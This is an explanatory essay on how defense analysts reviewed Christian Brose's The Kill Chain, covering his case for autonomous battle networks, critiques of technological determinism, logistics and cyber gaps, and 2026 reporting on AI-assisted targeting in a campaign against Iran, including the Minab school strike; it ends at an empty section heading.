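# How defense analysts have criticized and defended Christian Brose's The Kill Chain

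## What the book argues and who reviewed it

*The Kill Chain: Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare* is a 2020 book by Christian Brose, a former Senate aide who had become an executive at a weapons company. Brose argues that the United States would probably lose a war with China and that the Pentagon is buying the wrong kind of force to prevent it. He says the armed forces rely on small numbers of very expensive crewed ships, aircraft and tanks. He wants large networks of cheaper machines, many of them autonomous, meaning that people delegate military tasks to them, which they carry out without continuous human control. Officers, strategists and former officials reviewed the book in professional journals through the end of 2021, and most accepted his account of the problem, though fewer accepted his solution.

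Brose wrote speeches for secretaries of state Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice before joining Senator John McCain's staff in 2009. From 2015 to 2018 he was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which McCain chaired. According to the U.S. Congress' *Witness Biographies* (2020), he led the production, negotiation and passage of four annual defense authorization acts, which set military policy and authorize military spending. He joined the weapons start-up Anduril Industries in 2018 and was its chief strategy officer when the book came out. CEPA, a think tank, now lists him as president as well. He was still making much the same case in June 2026, when *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026) reported his call for large quantities of cheaper weapons, so that a war does not quickly use up the most advanced munitions. Brose therefore writes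 with inside knowledge of Pentagon briefings and a commercial interest in the remedy, since Anduril sells the kind of system he wants the Pentagon to buy.

### The kill chain

The title is a military term for three steps: understanding a situation, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. Suppose a drone films a column of enemy vehicles. An officer watching the video decides to attack, and an artillery battery fires. Soldiers call this "closing" the kill chain. If the enemy jams the video signal, or destroys the guns before they fire, the chain breaks. T. X. Hammes (2021), in a review also titled *The Kill Chain*, mentions a similar example from the book, in which Russian forces linked old artillery to new drones and cell phones.

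Hammes describes the kill chain as the steps from locating an enemy target to killing it. Brose defines the final step more broadly, as any action that helps achieve an objective, and adds that the result is more often non-lethal. Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, quotes this passage in *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III* (The National Interest, 2020).

Sakata (坂田), a colonel in Japan's Air Self-Defense Force, points out in a summary also titled *The Kill Chain* that a single fighter jet can close a kill chain by itself. Sakata explains that Brose considers such a chain fragile because everything depends on one machine. Brose would spread the steps across a battle network, meaning the sensors, communications, decision-makers and weapons that carry out kill chains together. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, interviewed Brose about this in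 May 2020, and the institute published the conversation as *Transcript* (2020). Brose told Clark that he built the book around the kill chain because he was less interested in particular platforms, the vehicles that carry sensors or weapons, than in how fast and on what scale a force can understand, decide and act.

### The argument

Brose begins with war games. He writes that the United States "lost almost every single time" in a decade of games against China, and that people in the Pentagon knew this while the public and most members of Congress did not. The Washington Examiner's *How China is positioning to neuter America's military status as top dog* quotes his description of such a defeat. Much of the American force would start the war thousands of miles away and need weeks to arrive. Cyberattacks would slow its movement, and Chinese forces would attack the undefended cargo ships and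 aircraft on the way. Lasers, jammers and missiles would disable the satellites that provide intelligence, communications and positioning. Chinese missiles would destroy aircraft in the region before they took off, and the carriers would have to sail away from China to stay out of range.

At the Brookings Institution's *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020), an online discussion of the book, Brose said the book's opening came from a briefing for senators in about 2017. The briefing, in which the defense analyst David Ochmanek took part, compared American forces with those of a peer competitor. Brose was shocked that the senators who voted on the budget had hardly heard of a problem that Pentagon specialists treated as familiar.

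Readers cannot check the claim because the games are classified, and Sakata notes that Brose refers to their results without giving details. This is a weakness because the outcome of a war game depends on what its designers assume about warning time, missile stocks and allies, and designers sometimes deliberately pick a hard case. Others have said similar things. In *Accelerate Change or Lose*, issued in August 2020, General Charles Q. Brown, then the new Air Force chief of staff, wrote that wargaming "suggests mission failure" if his service adapts too slowly. Pete Hegseth, soon to be defense secretary, said in November 2024 that "we lose every time". The Taipei Times (2025) reported that remark alongside a *New York Times* editorial on the "Overmatch brief", a classified Pentagon assessment of China's ability to destroy American forces. So Brose is unlikely to have misreported the general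 record, but an outsider still cannot tell why the American side lost, or whether the force he recommends would have done better in the same games.

Brose's explanation for the losses is partly historical. As Sakata summarizes it, Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, studied future war from 1991 to 1993. He took the idea of a "reconnaissance-strike complex" from Soviet writings. Such a network joins sensors to precise long-range weapons and so shortens the kill chain, and Marshall expected it to make many traditional forces vulnerable. From 1999 his office ran war games set around 2025 to 2030. In the results, written up in 2001, China found American forces quickly and destroyed them from far away. Donald Rumsfeld, the new defense secretary, began reforms, but after the September 11 attacks the Pentagon turned to counterterrorism. Meanwhile, China studied how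 the United States had fought in the Gulf War and built forces based on what it learned.

Brose argues that those forces target the assumptions behind the American way of fighting. At the Brookings Institution, he listed some of them: that bases in Asia would be safe, that the United States would have months to assemble its troops, and that its satellites and communications would keep working. Long-range missiles threaten the bases, while cyber and anti-satellite weapons threaten the satellites and communications. China does not have to match the United States ship for ship if it can stop American commanders from seeing the battle or sending orders.

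Meanwhile, Brose says, the Pentagon kept buying improved versions of the same platforms, which are few, costly, heavily crewed, hard to replace and too often unable to exchange information. He uses the F-35, the most advanced American fighter, to show how far military computing lags. By his figures, which Zakheim repeats in The National Interest, a computer that Nvidia sells for self-driving cars performs 320 trillion operations a second, 800 times the computing power aboard the F-35. The Pentagon develops and buys equipment through an acquisition system of rules, offices and budget processes, and Brose blames the incentives in that system more than the people who work in it.

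Brose proposes replacing the present force's few large machines with many small ones, cheap enough to lose. He told Clark that "unmanned" aircraft need many people on the ground, and that tens of thousands of US military personnel spend their time processing sensor information. With more autonomy, one person could command many machines. Brose calls this "human command, machine control", a phrase he credits to Clark and a collaborator. People would set the limits of a task and test the machine until they trusted it, much as officers now train and test subordinates. He also said the best battle network might consist entirely of older systems used in new ways, or of a mixture of old and new.

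Brose's goal is what he calls "defense without dominance". He thinks the military supremacy that the United States enjoyed after the Cold War was a historical exception and will not return, so American forces should aim at "preventing China from achieving a position of military dominance in Asia" without trying to restore their own. The United States would do to China what China has done to it, using missiles, sensors and autonomous systems to make the western Pacific too dangerous for an attacker to control. Brose still wants more American forces stationed in Asia before a war begins, and more capable allies. Hammes reads the expected result as parity with China, which Brose considers enough for deterrence. At the Brookings Institution event, Frank Rose, a fellow there, asked what the loss of conventional superiority meant for nuclear strategy. Brose said that he did not want to live in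 a world where every dispute with China went to the brink of nuclear war. He would rather rebuild conventional deterrence around a more modest goal.

### The reviews

Jonathan Wong, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, reviewed the book for the online magazine *War on the Rocks* on July 2, 2020. Wong (2020) opens *Book Review* with a tactical radio that the military canceled after spending $6 billion on it between 1996 and 2011 without producing a single set. Harris Communications, which had failed to win the contract, spent $200 million of its own money on a less ambitious radio that became standard in the Army and Marine Corps. The story closely fits Brose's complaint about the acquisition system.

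The two most favorable reviews followed that autumn. Martin L. Cook (2020), in a *Naval War College Review* piece titled *The Kill Chain*, recommended the book as required reading for defense scholars and military officers. Zakheim's essay, dated October 18, 2020 in The National Interest, is nearly as favorable and much longer. He supports Brose's account of Pentagon inertia with stories from his own years there, but concedes that many of the recommendations are still only visions.

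Later reviewers judged Brose's diagnosis separately from his remedy. Hammes, a research fellow at the National Defense University, wrote in its journal *PRISM* in March 2021 that the book was clearly worth reading, but that Brose had left out strategy and had no plan for changing Congress's incentives. Justin Lynch, an Army National Guard officer then working for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, reached a similar view in a review for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He found the diagnosis accurate but the remedy unconvincing, and he thought Brose confused winning battles with winning wars. Lynch's review appears to date from 2020 or 2021, since he wrote that American forces had been in Afghanistan for nearly twenty years.

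Mitchell White, a former Army officer, wrote the harshest review. In *#Reviewing The Kill Chain*, published by The Strategy Bridge in August 2021, he praised the chapters on bureaucratic failure but complained that Brose never connects them to a workable alternative. The last review, Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Sukman's *The Kill Chain*, appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly* in December 2021. Sukman called the book an "essential contribution" but also alarmist, and he objected that Brose wants new machines without an operational concept, meaning a tested description of how forces would use them together.

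Reactions outside the journals were similar. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, told Brose at the Brookings Institution event that his diagnosis was "largely right" but that she wanted more about the people who would serve in such a force. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the Washington Examiner that swarms of uncrewed aircraft belonged in the future force and that no single solution would be enough. The columnist David Ignatius was more enthusiastic, writing in *The Washington Post* that the book was the "most provocative critique" of American defense policy he had read in years (as reported in Intelligent Aerospace, 2020).

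### Cook's case for the diagnosis

Cook gives the plainest defense of Brose's account of the problem. He first notes that Brose, as a close aide to McCain, was well placed to know what the armed forces face. He then describes three simultaneous failures: the forces have the wrong structure, the acquisition system that supplies them is too slow, and the assumptions behind both date from an abnormal period when no rival could challenge the United States.

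The military argument is that American power depends on aircraft carriers and on fighters with a fairly short range. The fighters need tanker aircraft to refuel them, and the tankers are as easy to target as the carriers. China and Russia now have better sensors to find all of these and large numbers of missiles to hit them. American planners have also assumed that they would have months to move forces from the continental United States without interference, which a capable enemy would not allow. These ships and aircraft cost so much and take so long to build that the United States could not replace its losses during the war. Cook and Brose both conclude that the advantage will go to the side that can combine information from many sensors and share it, which depends more on software than on hardware.

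Cook also approves of Brose's proposed solutions. Swarms of autonomous systems in decentralized networks could survive against an equal or even a technologically superior enemy. Forces that could make cheap replacements near the front, for example by 3D printing, would need shorter supply lines. Cook finds Brose balanced on allies because Brose agrees with President Trump that some contribute too little but insists that the United States cannot do without them. Reforming the acquisition system will be difficult but possible if the armed services become much more skilled at politics.

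Cook makes the case clearly, but he mostly restates Brose's reasoning and adds little evidence of his own. He also goes further than Brose in one place, writing that missiles and sensors make the large platforms "unsurvivable" in any direct engagement, whereas Brose told the Brookings Institution audience that the country would probably need aircraft carriers for many years. Cook most firmly defends a narrower point, which holds up even if the remedy is wrong. He concludes that officers and planners should take the warning seriously and give up the complacency that came with decades of unchallenged power, whether or not readers agree with Brose on everything.

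### Uptake in the Air Force

At least one service chief took the book seriously. In *Accelerate Change or Lose*, Brown wrote that the United States was losing its military advantages, and his first footnote lists recent publications that give the same warning. *The Kill Chain* is first on the list, ahead of articles by Senators Inhofe and Reed and by Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief. Much of the paper is close to Brose's argument. Brown warned his airmen to expect losses on the scale of the Second World War, called for an end to debates about individual platforms, and wanted to drop programs that were no longer affordable or would arrive too late. In a blog post, *Observations*, an airman recalls that both Brown and JoAnne Bass, the new chief master sergeant of the Air Force, recommended the book soon after their selection. Brown's citation also helped the book reach readers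 abroad. Sakata mentions the citation at the start of his summary for Japanese officers.

Analysts at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, also agreed with Brose that China and Russia were better at building kill chains (Niewood and Grant, 2020, *Battle Networks*). They added a cause that he had not discussed: nobody in the American defense establishment is responsible for building kill chains that cross service boundaries.

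Brown adopted only part of Brose's argument. He cited Brose on the danger, but said the Air Force should reform to "remain the most dominant and respected Air Force in the world", whereas Brose had asked the armed forces to stop planning for dominance.

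## Does the faster kill chain win wars?

Hammes summarizes the book's central thesis as a prediction that the side with the fastest and most effective kill chain will win a modern war. Several reviewers thought this gave technology too much credit. In effect, they accuse Brose of technological determinism, the view that technology decides wars more than strategy, politics or skill does, although none of them uses the term.

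Lynch and Sukman differ on what Brose claims. In his Modern War Institute review, Lynch says the book treats kill chains as the "sole factor" in military success or failure. Sukman reports a more modest claim, that a war with China or Russia will depend on whether the United States can keep its own kill chain working while it breaks the enemy's. Any war that the better-armed side lost would refute the claim Lynch describes. Sukman's version is harder to refute because it covers only wars against capable opponents, and an army that cannot find its enemy or send orders is in serious trouble whatever its strategy.

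### Combat and war

Lynch takes his argument from the strategist Colin Gray, who accused American military leaders of confusing combat with war. Gray warned that "the enemy is not just a target set". Lynch thinks Brose makes the same mistake, because destroying targets quickly is different from achieving a political objective. He partly blames this confusion for American difficulties in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan.

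Lynch illustrates the point with Iraq. If the United States had built Brose's force in the 1990s, he writes, it might have defeated Saddam Hussein's army even more quickly in 2003 and then made the same political mistakes. The example works because the invasion was already fast. American troops took Baghdad in about three weeks, and the worst trouble came afterwards, when they had to run the country and fight an insurgency. Winning a week earlier would not have helped anyone govern Iraq, so a faster kill chain is not enough to win a war of that kind.

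The example is weaker evidence about the war that worries Brose. In 2003 the United States was almost certain to win the fighting, and it wanted to replace a government. In a war over Taiwan it might lose the fighting, and its main aim would be to stop an invasion, which it could nearly achieve by sinking the invasion fleet. China could still impose a blockade or try again, so American leaders would need some idea of how to end the war, but they would first need a force that could stop the fleet.

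Brose had partly answered Lynch in advance. At the Brookings Institution in May 2020, he called China a challenge that "goes far beyond the military" and said that other tools of power might matter even more. He also defined victory as every day a rival decides not to pick a fight with the United States or its friends. That definition is about deterrence, and a rival deciding whether to attack will think hard about how the combat would go. Gray's remark about target sets also doesn't quite fit Brose's definition of the kill chain, which, in the passage Zakheim quotes in The National Interest, includes actions in "contests short of war".

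At the same event, Karlin found it "profoundly ironic" to speak of thirty years of American military dominance when the country had spent at least two-thirds of that time in long wars that were inconclusive at best. Brose answered her other questions but did not respond to this one. Her objection is close to Lynch's argument, because the United States did not win in Iraq or Afghanistan even while it had the supremacy whose loss Brose describes.

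### What the book leaves out

Hammes objects more mildly that Brose writes almost exclusively about the kill chain and neglects strategy, resources, operational concepts and training, all of which have decided wars in the past. White, writing in The Strategy Bridge, counted 125 uses of the term in the book's roughly 220 pages. But an author can write about one cause of defeat without believing it is the only one. The omissions seriously weaken Brose's argument only where the missing subject would change his advice.

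The Kill Chain partly addresses two of the items that Hammes lists as missing. Brose's strategic aim is to deny China dominance, and Sukman treats the move from an offensive to a defensive culture and doctrine as the book's second central thesis. On resources, Hammes himself reports that Brose wants to set aside 5 percent of the military budget, almost $40 billion, for innovation.

Training is a more serious gap. Karlin asked what a force with fewer and fewer people would look like. Brose replied that he had deliberately left out talent management because it needed its own book, though he agreed it was central. In Brose's Hudson Institute interview, Clark suggested that American officers might have an advantage over Chinese ones because they are trained to improvise when they lose contact with headquarters, a practice called mission command. Brose agreed but said the American military would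 have to relearn much of it. He also says Chinese forces would attack American communications from the start. The military would then depend on officers who could act without the battle network, an ability the Pentagon cannot buy from a technology company.

White's own complaint is that Brose says too little about politics. Brose wants people to fight increasingly through machines, often from far away, but White finds only a few paragraphs on the implications, and those argue that remote warfare is more ethical than current methods. White fears that countries could begin fighting this way on a large scale before their politics has adapted. He directs readers to Jack McDonald of King's College London, who has studied what makes remote warfare legitimate under international norms and in domestic government.

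According to Hammes, Brose's ethical standard is that an autonomous weapon should decide better than people do under the stress of combat, even if imperfectly. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a machine should fire at a particular target, but it does not help a legislature decide whether to allow a campaign that puts few of its own soldiers at risk, or whom to hold responsible when the campaign goes wrong. White's objection would therefore stand even if every weapon met the standard.

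### Sukman and effects-based operations

Sukman thinks it is foolish to buy new platforms before testing an operational concept for them. He cites effects-based operations, a doctrine that was influential in the American military until 2008, as a warning.

The idea grew out of Deptula's 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013) explains that planners began with the effect they wanted, such as an enemy who could not coordinate his forces, and then chose attacks that would produce it, with destroying the enemy's army as one option among several. The planners treated Iraq as a system and attacked its important parts all at once, hitting about 150 sets of targets on the first day. The Iraqis shut down some power plants to keep them from being bombed, which served the planners' purpose as well as destroying them would have.

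U.S. Joint Forces Command, which was then responsible for developing ways for the services to fight together, later made the doctrine more ambitious by adding computer modeling and long checklists. Staff officers hoped to predict how an attack on one part of an enemy's system would change the behavior of the rest.

General James Mattis took over U.S. Joint Forces Command in November 2007 and dropped effects-based operations the following August. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argued that the doctrine required unattainable knowledge of the enemy and wrongly assumed that war is predictable, even though opponents have free will. He cited Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah. Israeli supporters of the doctrine had believed that precise air attacks on critical military systems could immobilize an enemy with little or no ground fighting, while thousands of officers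 could not understand its vocabulary. Mattis admitted that the American military had "fast-tracked some operational concepts" before they were proven. He still considered effects-based thinking useful for attacking power grids, railways and other "closed systems", whose responses planners can measure.

The Air Force's supporters dispute this verdict. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that promotes the Air Force, says Joint Forces Command had added the modeling over Air Force objections, and Mattis then rejected a sound idea along with the additions. It also says that advocates of ground power saw the doctrine as a threat to their budgets. By 2013 the Air Force was preparing to restate its support in a new doctrine document.

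This history supports Sukman's call for testing, but it is an awkward comparison with Brose. Effects-based operations was an operational concept that officers spread too quickly, whereas Sukman accuses Brose of having no concept at all.

Mattis's distinction between closed systems and human opponents is more useful here, though he wrote twelve years before the book came out, so applying it to Brose is an inference. Brose told Clark that the Pentagon should hold an annual competition and give money to whoever does best at goals such as reducing the time needed to close a kill chain. The time between finding a target and hitting it is easy to measure. It is much harder to measure whether an enemy is closer to giving up, and an organization that rewards only speed may stop trying to find out.

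### Brose on new ways of fighting

Brose does not think new machines are enough by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with strict technological determinism. He complained to Clark that people talked about new technologies as if the armed forces could "layer them on top" of what they already had and carry on as before. White notes that the book also warns that new technology cannot save America if it stays attached to the existing way of war.

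Brose also conceded that much of his argument was old. Advocates of network-centric warfare, a 1990s idea for gaining an advantage by linking forces through shared information, had said very similar things twenty to thirty years earlier. He concluded that they had mostly been right and that bad incentives had kept the Pentagon from acting on their advice. But when Gray complained about confusing combat with war, he was criticizing the American military's "much-trumpeted transformation", a reform program that drew on the same ideas. If Gray was right, a critic could argue that better incentives would only help the Pentagon make that mistake faster.

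At a Brookings Institution event, the moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, asked Brose how the Pentagon could achieve something close to a revolution by moving only 5 percent of its budget. Brose described a long transition in which the military would have to experiment, and said he had only a general sense of the right answers. None of the other speakers challenged his belief that technology was changing war quickly.

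Sukman's version of the charge remains the strongest of the three after these replies. Brose agrees that new equipment needs new ways of fighting, but he leaves most of the detail to future experiments. The interview describes war games that Clark helped run, in which players used large numbers of expendable machines to keep the enemy's defenses busy while a few other platforms attacked command posts and long-range sensors. That is the beginning of an operational concept, but it comes more from Clark's work than from Brose's. Lynch's charge holds in a weaker form, that a faster kill chain does not win a war by itself, and Brose does not say otherwise when asked directly. Hammes is right about the omissions, but only the one on training seriously weakens Brose's argument.

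### Maven and the Minab strike

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, tested what very fast targeting could achieve. The armed forces used the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines data from different sources, identifies the most important targets and helps people choose weapons for them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One of those strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By the White House's count, American forces hit over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

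Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Brose had asked for nearly the same thing in 2020. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the leaders running the war had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Applying his remark to Brose's book is an inference. Still, the campaign looks a lot like Lynch's imaginary war in Iraq. The United States found and destroyed targets very quickly and killed the head of the enemy government, but did not get the political result it wanted.

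Brose accepts that the war did not go as planned. In June 2026, Stassis quoted him as saying that the United States and Israel had done enormous damage but that "Iran's still in the fight". Unlike Feldstein, Brose attributed this to Iran's low-cost drones and other weapons that let a weaker country keep fighting. He could also argue that the Pentagon had done what he warned against in 2020 by adding new software to its existing weapons.

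The two explanations are compatible, but the exhausted target list fits Feldstein's better. A commander who has already struck nearly everything on his list gains little by striking faster. But the list might have been incomplete. If Iran's drone launchers were missing from it because nobody could find them, the American kill chain was failing at its first step, which would support Brose's argument. Iran is also far weaker than China, so the war tests whether speed brings victory but provides little evidence about whether a slower force would lose to an equal.

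On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Estimates of the total death toll range from about 150 to 175. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

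Accounts of the cause differ, mainly over AI's role. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military had used outdated information and that investigators did not yet know who had failed to check it. Citing the Times, Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school* adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school a target and that officials thought AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) agreed with those officials.

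The Decoder's later report, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relays a Los Angeles Times account in which an intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note, and separate computer systems failed to share information. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that did find fault with the use of AI. According to the summary in Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials said overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline overstates this evidence, which makes AI one of several causes.

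In July, AP (2026) found that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame for the strike. Two weeks later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

These reports cover the strike, not *The Kill Chain*, so any lesson for the book is again an inference. A defender of Brose could cite the analyst's note. Someone in the American government had the right information, but poorly connected systems helped keep it from the people choosing targets, a kind of failure Brose criticizes through much of the book. A critic could reply that speed made the old mistake harder to catch. Feldstein says operators have very little time to check what the software gives them. Larry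 Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can "speed up that type of error" if it simply copies what the military already does.

People make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Brose allows for this in his standard for autonomous weapons, which requires only that a machine do better than people under stress. The same comparison makes sense for Maven, although it recommends targets to people and does not fire by itself. Lewis says a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse unless it checks the results afterwards. Without a published investigation, the public cannot tell whether human analysts working more slowly would have noticed the school.

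## Older platforms, supply lines and an enemy that adapts

Brose's second claim is that the United States relies too heavily on legacy platforms, meaning established types such as aircraft carriers and crewed fighters. His argument is mostly about distance. Chinese missiles reach far out to sea, and Zakheim's essay in The National Interest puts the DF-17's range at up to 1,550 miles. A carrier kept beyond that range must rely on the vulnerable tankers that Cook describes to refuel its fighters. In his May 2020 Diplomatic Courier review, *Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare*, Joshua Huminski adds that the United States has only 11 carriers and no spares in dry dock.

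In The Strategy Bridge, White accuses Brose of setting up the "expeditionary" approach, in which a few advanced ships and aircraft cross an ocean to fight, as a straw man so that he can offer Silicon Valley's methods as the cure. The label doesn't fit well, since a straw man is a position that nobody holds and the Pentagon really did buy the F-22, the F-35 and the Ford-class carrier. White never argues that they would survive a war with China. His better complaint is that Brose fails to connect his remedy to "the logistical realities of wide oceans".

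### Crossing the oceans

White builds this argument from Brose's chapter on defense without dominance, where Brose writes that nearly all the forces needed to stop an attack by a great power must be "right where war might occur". Brose therefore wants large numbers of autonomous systems, missiles and electronic weapons in Europe and Asia, and eventually factories there to replace losses. White points out that someone has to ship these across an ocean, supply them and defend them. Bases and factories cannot move, so he thinks protecting them would require dominance of the land, air and cyberspace around them. Brose would then be relying on expeditionary warfare, which he says is failing, and on the dominance he wants Americans to stop expecting.

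Part of this criticism is unfair to Brose. White compares the plan to the buildup before Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq, but in that war the United States moved its forces after the crisis had begun. Brose wants forces in place beforehand because China would attack the ships carrying them. In a 2020 review in the New York Journal of Books, Lenaburg notes that nearly all American plans in the Cold War relied on troops already in Europe to hold off a Soviet invasion. A base can also keep operating without dominating the region around it if its defenders can shoot down enough missiles and repair the damage from the rest.

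Brose knows that this condition is difficult to meet. *Reimagining Defense Strategy* (Bradford, 2021) summarizes a talk in which he said that American forces could no longer count on safe bases or supply lines. In his 2020 interview with Clark, Brose wanted the Pentagon to pay whoever could best keep its forward bases from becoming "smoking holes in the ground" within 48 hours, and said he didn't care how they did it. A competition is a reasonable way to look for a solution, but Brose was proposing to put more equipment on those bases before anyone had found one.

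Brose's answer to the supply problem, which Cook approved of, is to shorten supply lines by making cheap replacements near the front. This would help with simple airframes and spare parts. But a factory near the front would still need electronics, explosives and fuel, most of which would have to come by sea, and it would give the enemy another fixed target. Anduril itself has built its big new plant in Columbus, Ohio, where, according to Stassis, it makes a range of munitions, and missiles made there have to cross the Pacific just as Tomahawks do.

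Cheap machines also tend to have short ranges. Wills's *In Defense of Aircraft Carriers and a Navy that is Not ‘Broken’* (2025) observes that drones do well in the Black Sea because the distances are small. In the Pacific they would have to fly hundreds or thousands of miles on a battery or a small engine, which can provide "speed or range, but not both". The United States could station short-range drones closer to China, but then it would need more of the exposed bases White worries about. It could instead buy larger machines, such as the robotic fighters and submarines that Anduril is developing. Those can travel farther, but they cost more, so the Pentagon could afford fewer.

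### Cyber security and the enemy's response

White also criticizes the book for not explaining how the United States would protect the much larger network that Brose wants to build. White reports that the words "cyber" and "security" never appear together in the book's prose, even in the chapter on a military internet of things. A word search can miss a discussion in other terms, and Brose does address cyberattacks. Chinese hackers slow the American deployment in the book's opening scenario, and Hammes lists cyber weapons among the technologies that, in Brose's account, are making American platforms obsolete.

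This gap is serious because an enemy could do a lot of damage with cyberattacks before any shooting started. The Cipher Brief (2026) notes that even an ordinary deployment relies on automated cranes at ports, computerized dispatching on railroads, and logistics software for fuel deliveries. An attacker who corrupted the cargo records could send supplies to the wrong place without damaging any ships or aircraft.

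Few reviewers make the related objection that Brose plans for an enemy who doesn't adapt. Huminski comes closest, asking what happens when China gets inside the American network and spreads confusion, or denies its use altogether. He says Brose acknowledges the danger but "does not fully explore" it. Lynch's objection in his Modern War Institute review is mainly about political aims. Sukman finds in the book a contest in which each side tries to break the other's kill chain, which hardly suggests a passive enemy. Some Goodreads readers have nearly the opposite complaint, that the opening scenario assumes Chinese weapons would work perfectly and ignores the American response.

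Brose's partial answer is edge computing, in which machines process information where they collect it. A drone that can interpret its own video needs fewer messages from headquarters, so jamming does less harm. Huminski grants that Brose explains the benefits but asks what troops should do when the machines fail. He mentions that the Navy was teaching midshipmen to use a sextant in case GPS stopped working. Russian jamming has already caused problems for Anduril's own drones in Ukraine.

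### What it takes to hit a carrier

Defenders of carriers can use the idea of the kill chain against Brose. In 19FortyFive's *U.S. Navy Aircraft Carriers Now Have a ‘Battleship’ Problem*, published in January 2026, Steve Balestrieri writes that to sink a carrier, China would have to find and track it with satellites, radars, scouts or drones, correct the missile's course in flight, and then get the missile past fighters, jammers, decoys and interceptors. He says China has never shown in combat that it can do all this. He suspects Hegseth exaggerated in suggesting that 15 hypersonic missiles might destroy ten carriers in the first 20 minutes of a war.

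A longer chain gives an attack more chances to fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack has five steps: find the carrier, track it, send its position to the missile crew, update the missile in flight, and get through the defenses. If each step works 80 percent of the time, regardless of the others, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

Firing more missiles helps only with the last step. Every missile in a salvo depends on the same first four steps, which have about a 41 percent chance of all succeeding, so even an unlimited salvo could not have a better chance of a hit. But three separate attempts, each with a 33 percent chance, would give China about a 70 percent chance of at least one hit. A long chain therefore protects a carrier better in a single raid than in a long war.

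The same calculation applies to American networks. A swarm of American drones hunting a Chinese invasion fleet would also have to find it, track it, pass on its position and get through its defenses, while Chinese jamming made every step less reliable. Brose's answer is to provide several ways of doing each step. If each step had two independent sensors or radio links that each worked 80 percent of the time, both would fail only 4 percent of the time, and the whole chain would work about 82 percent of the time. This is a strong argument for a network over a single platform, but it depends on the sensors and links being independent. If they all rely on the same satellite or software, one successful attack disables them all, and the chain's odds of working drop back toward 33 percent. White's point about cyber security therefore affects the main benefit Brose expects from a network.

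Balestrieri also notes that China has three carriers and plans to have as many as nine by 2035, so it evidently doesn't think they are obsolete. By his own account, though, China wants them for operations far from home and for protecting its trade. That is evidence that carriers are useful, but only weak evidence that one could survive near an enemy coast full of missiles.

Wills has a better argument, although he was answering John Ferrari, a retired Army general, rather than Brose. Wills concedes that carriers have always been vulnerable, but says their advantage is that the Navy can change the aircraft on board. The USS *Carl Vinson* entered service in 1982 and now flies the F-35C. The Navy plans for about 60 percent of a carrier's aircraft to be uncrewed by 2040. A carrier could therefore bring some of the machines Brose favors within range of a distant battle without a base on land.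 But the carrier would still be a single, very expensive ship, and losing it would mean losing everything on board.

### Brose on keeping older systems

Zakheim read the book as showing that new technology was already making many of the Pentagon's most advanced weapons obsolescent. Brose has been more cautious when speaking, conceding that the best network "could be all legacy systems used in new ways". He told Clark in May 2020 that much of the force would be older systems at first, and that new machines would replace them as they proved better. He also said that the yearly competitions he proposed would be of limited use for very large programs such as carriers.

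He repeated much of this in an interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded on April 6. He said the war in Ukraine had not shown that tanks were obsolete. He also said the United States should buy more of its existing advanced missiles, and he called for a "high-low mix", in which forces fire a few costly weapons with many cheap ones. In June, Stassis quoted him as saying that the government should not "stop buying the exquisite weapons" and buy only Anduril's. "Exquisite" is his term for advanced weapons that are expensive and scarce.

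In supporting a mix of old and new systems, Brose is restating a position he has held from the start. He conceded nothing about carriers in his June remark, which was about munitions such as the Tomahawk. His position on funding has softened more. In 2020 he expected the Pentagon to build the new force with shrinking resources, and Huminski complained that Brose never explained in the book how it could afford to. By April 2026, Brose wanted a larger budget so that the Pentagon could buy old and new systems together for a while, arguing that new programs are the first to lose funding when money is short.

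This position is more comfortable for the president of a company whose robotic fighter is meant to fly alongside the F-35. It also postpones the book's hardest choice, which is what to give up. But Brose still complains about spending priorities. He told the Hoover Institution that most of a proposed $1.5 trillion defense budget would still go to legacy systems, their upkeep and personnel, and he guessed that newer kinds of weapons would get less than a tenth.

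### Carriers, drones and missiles in Operation Epic Fury

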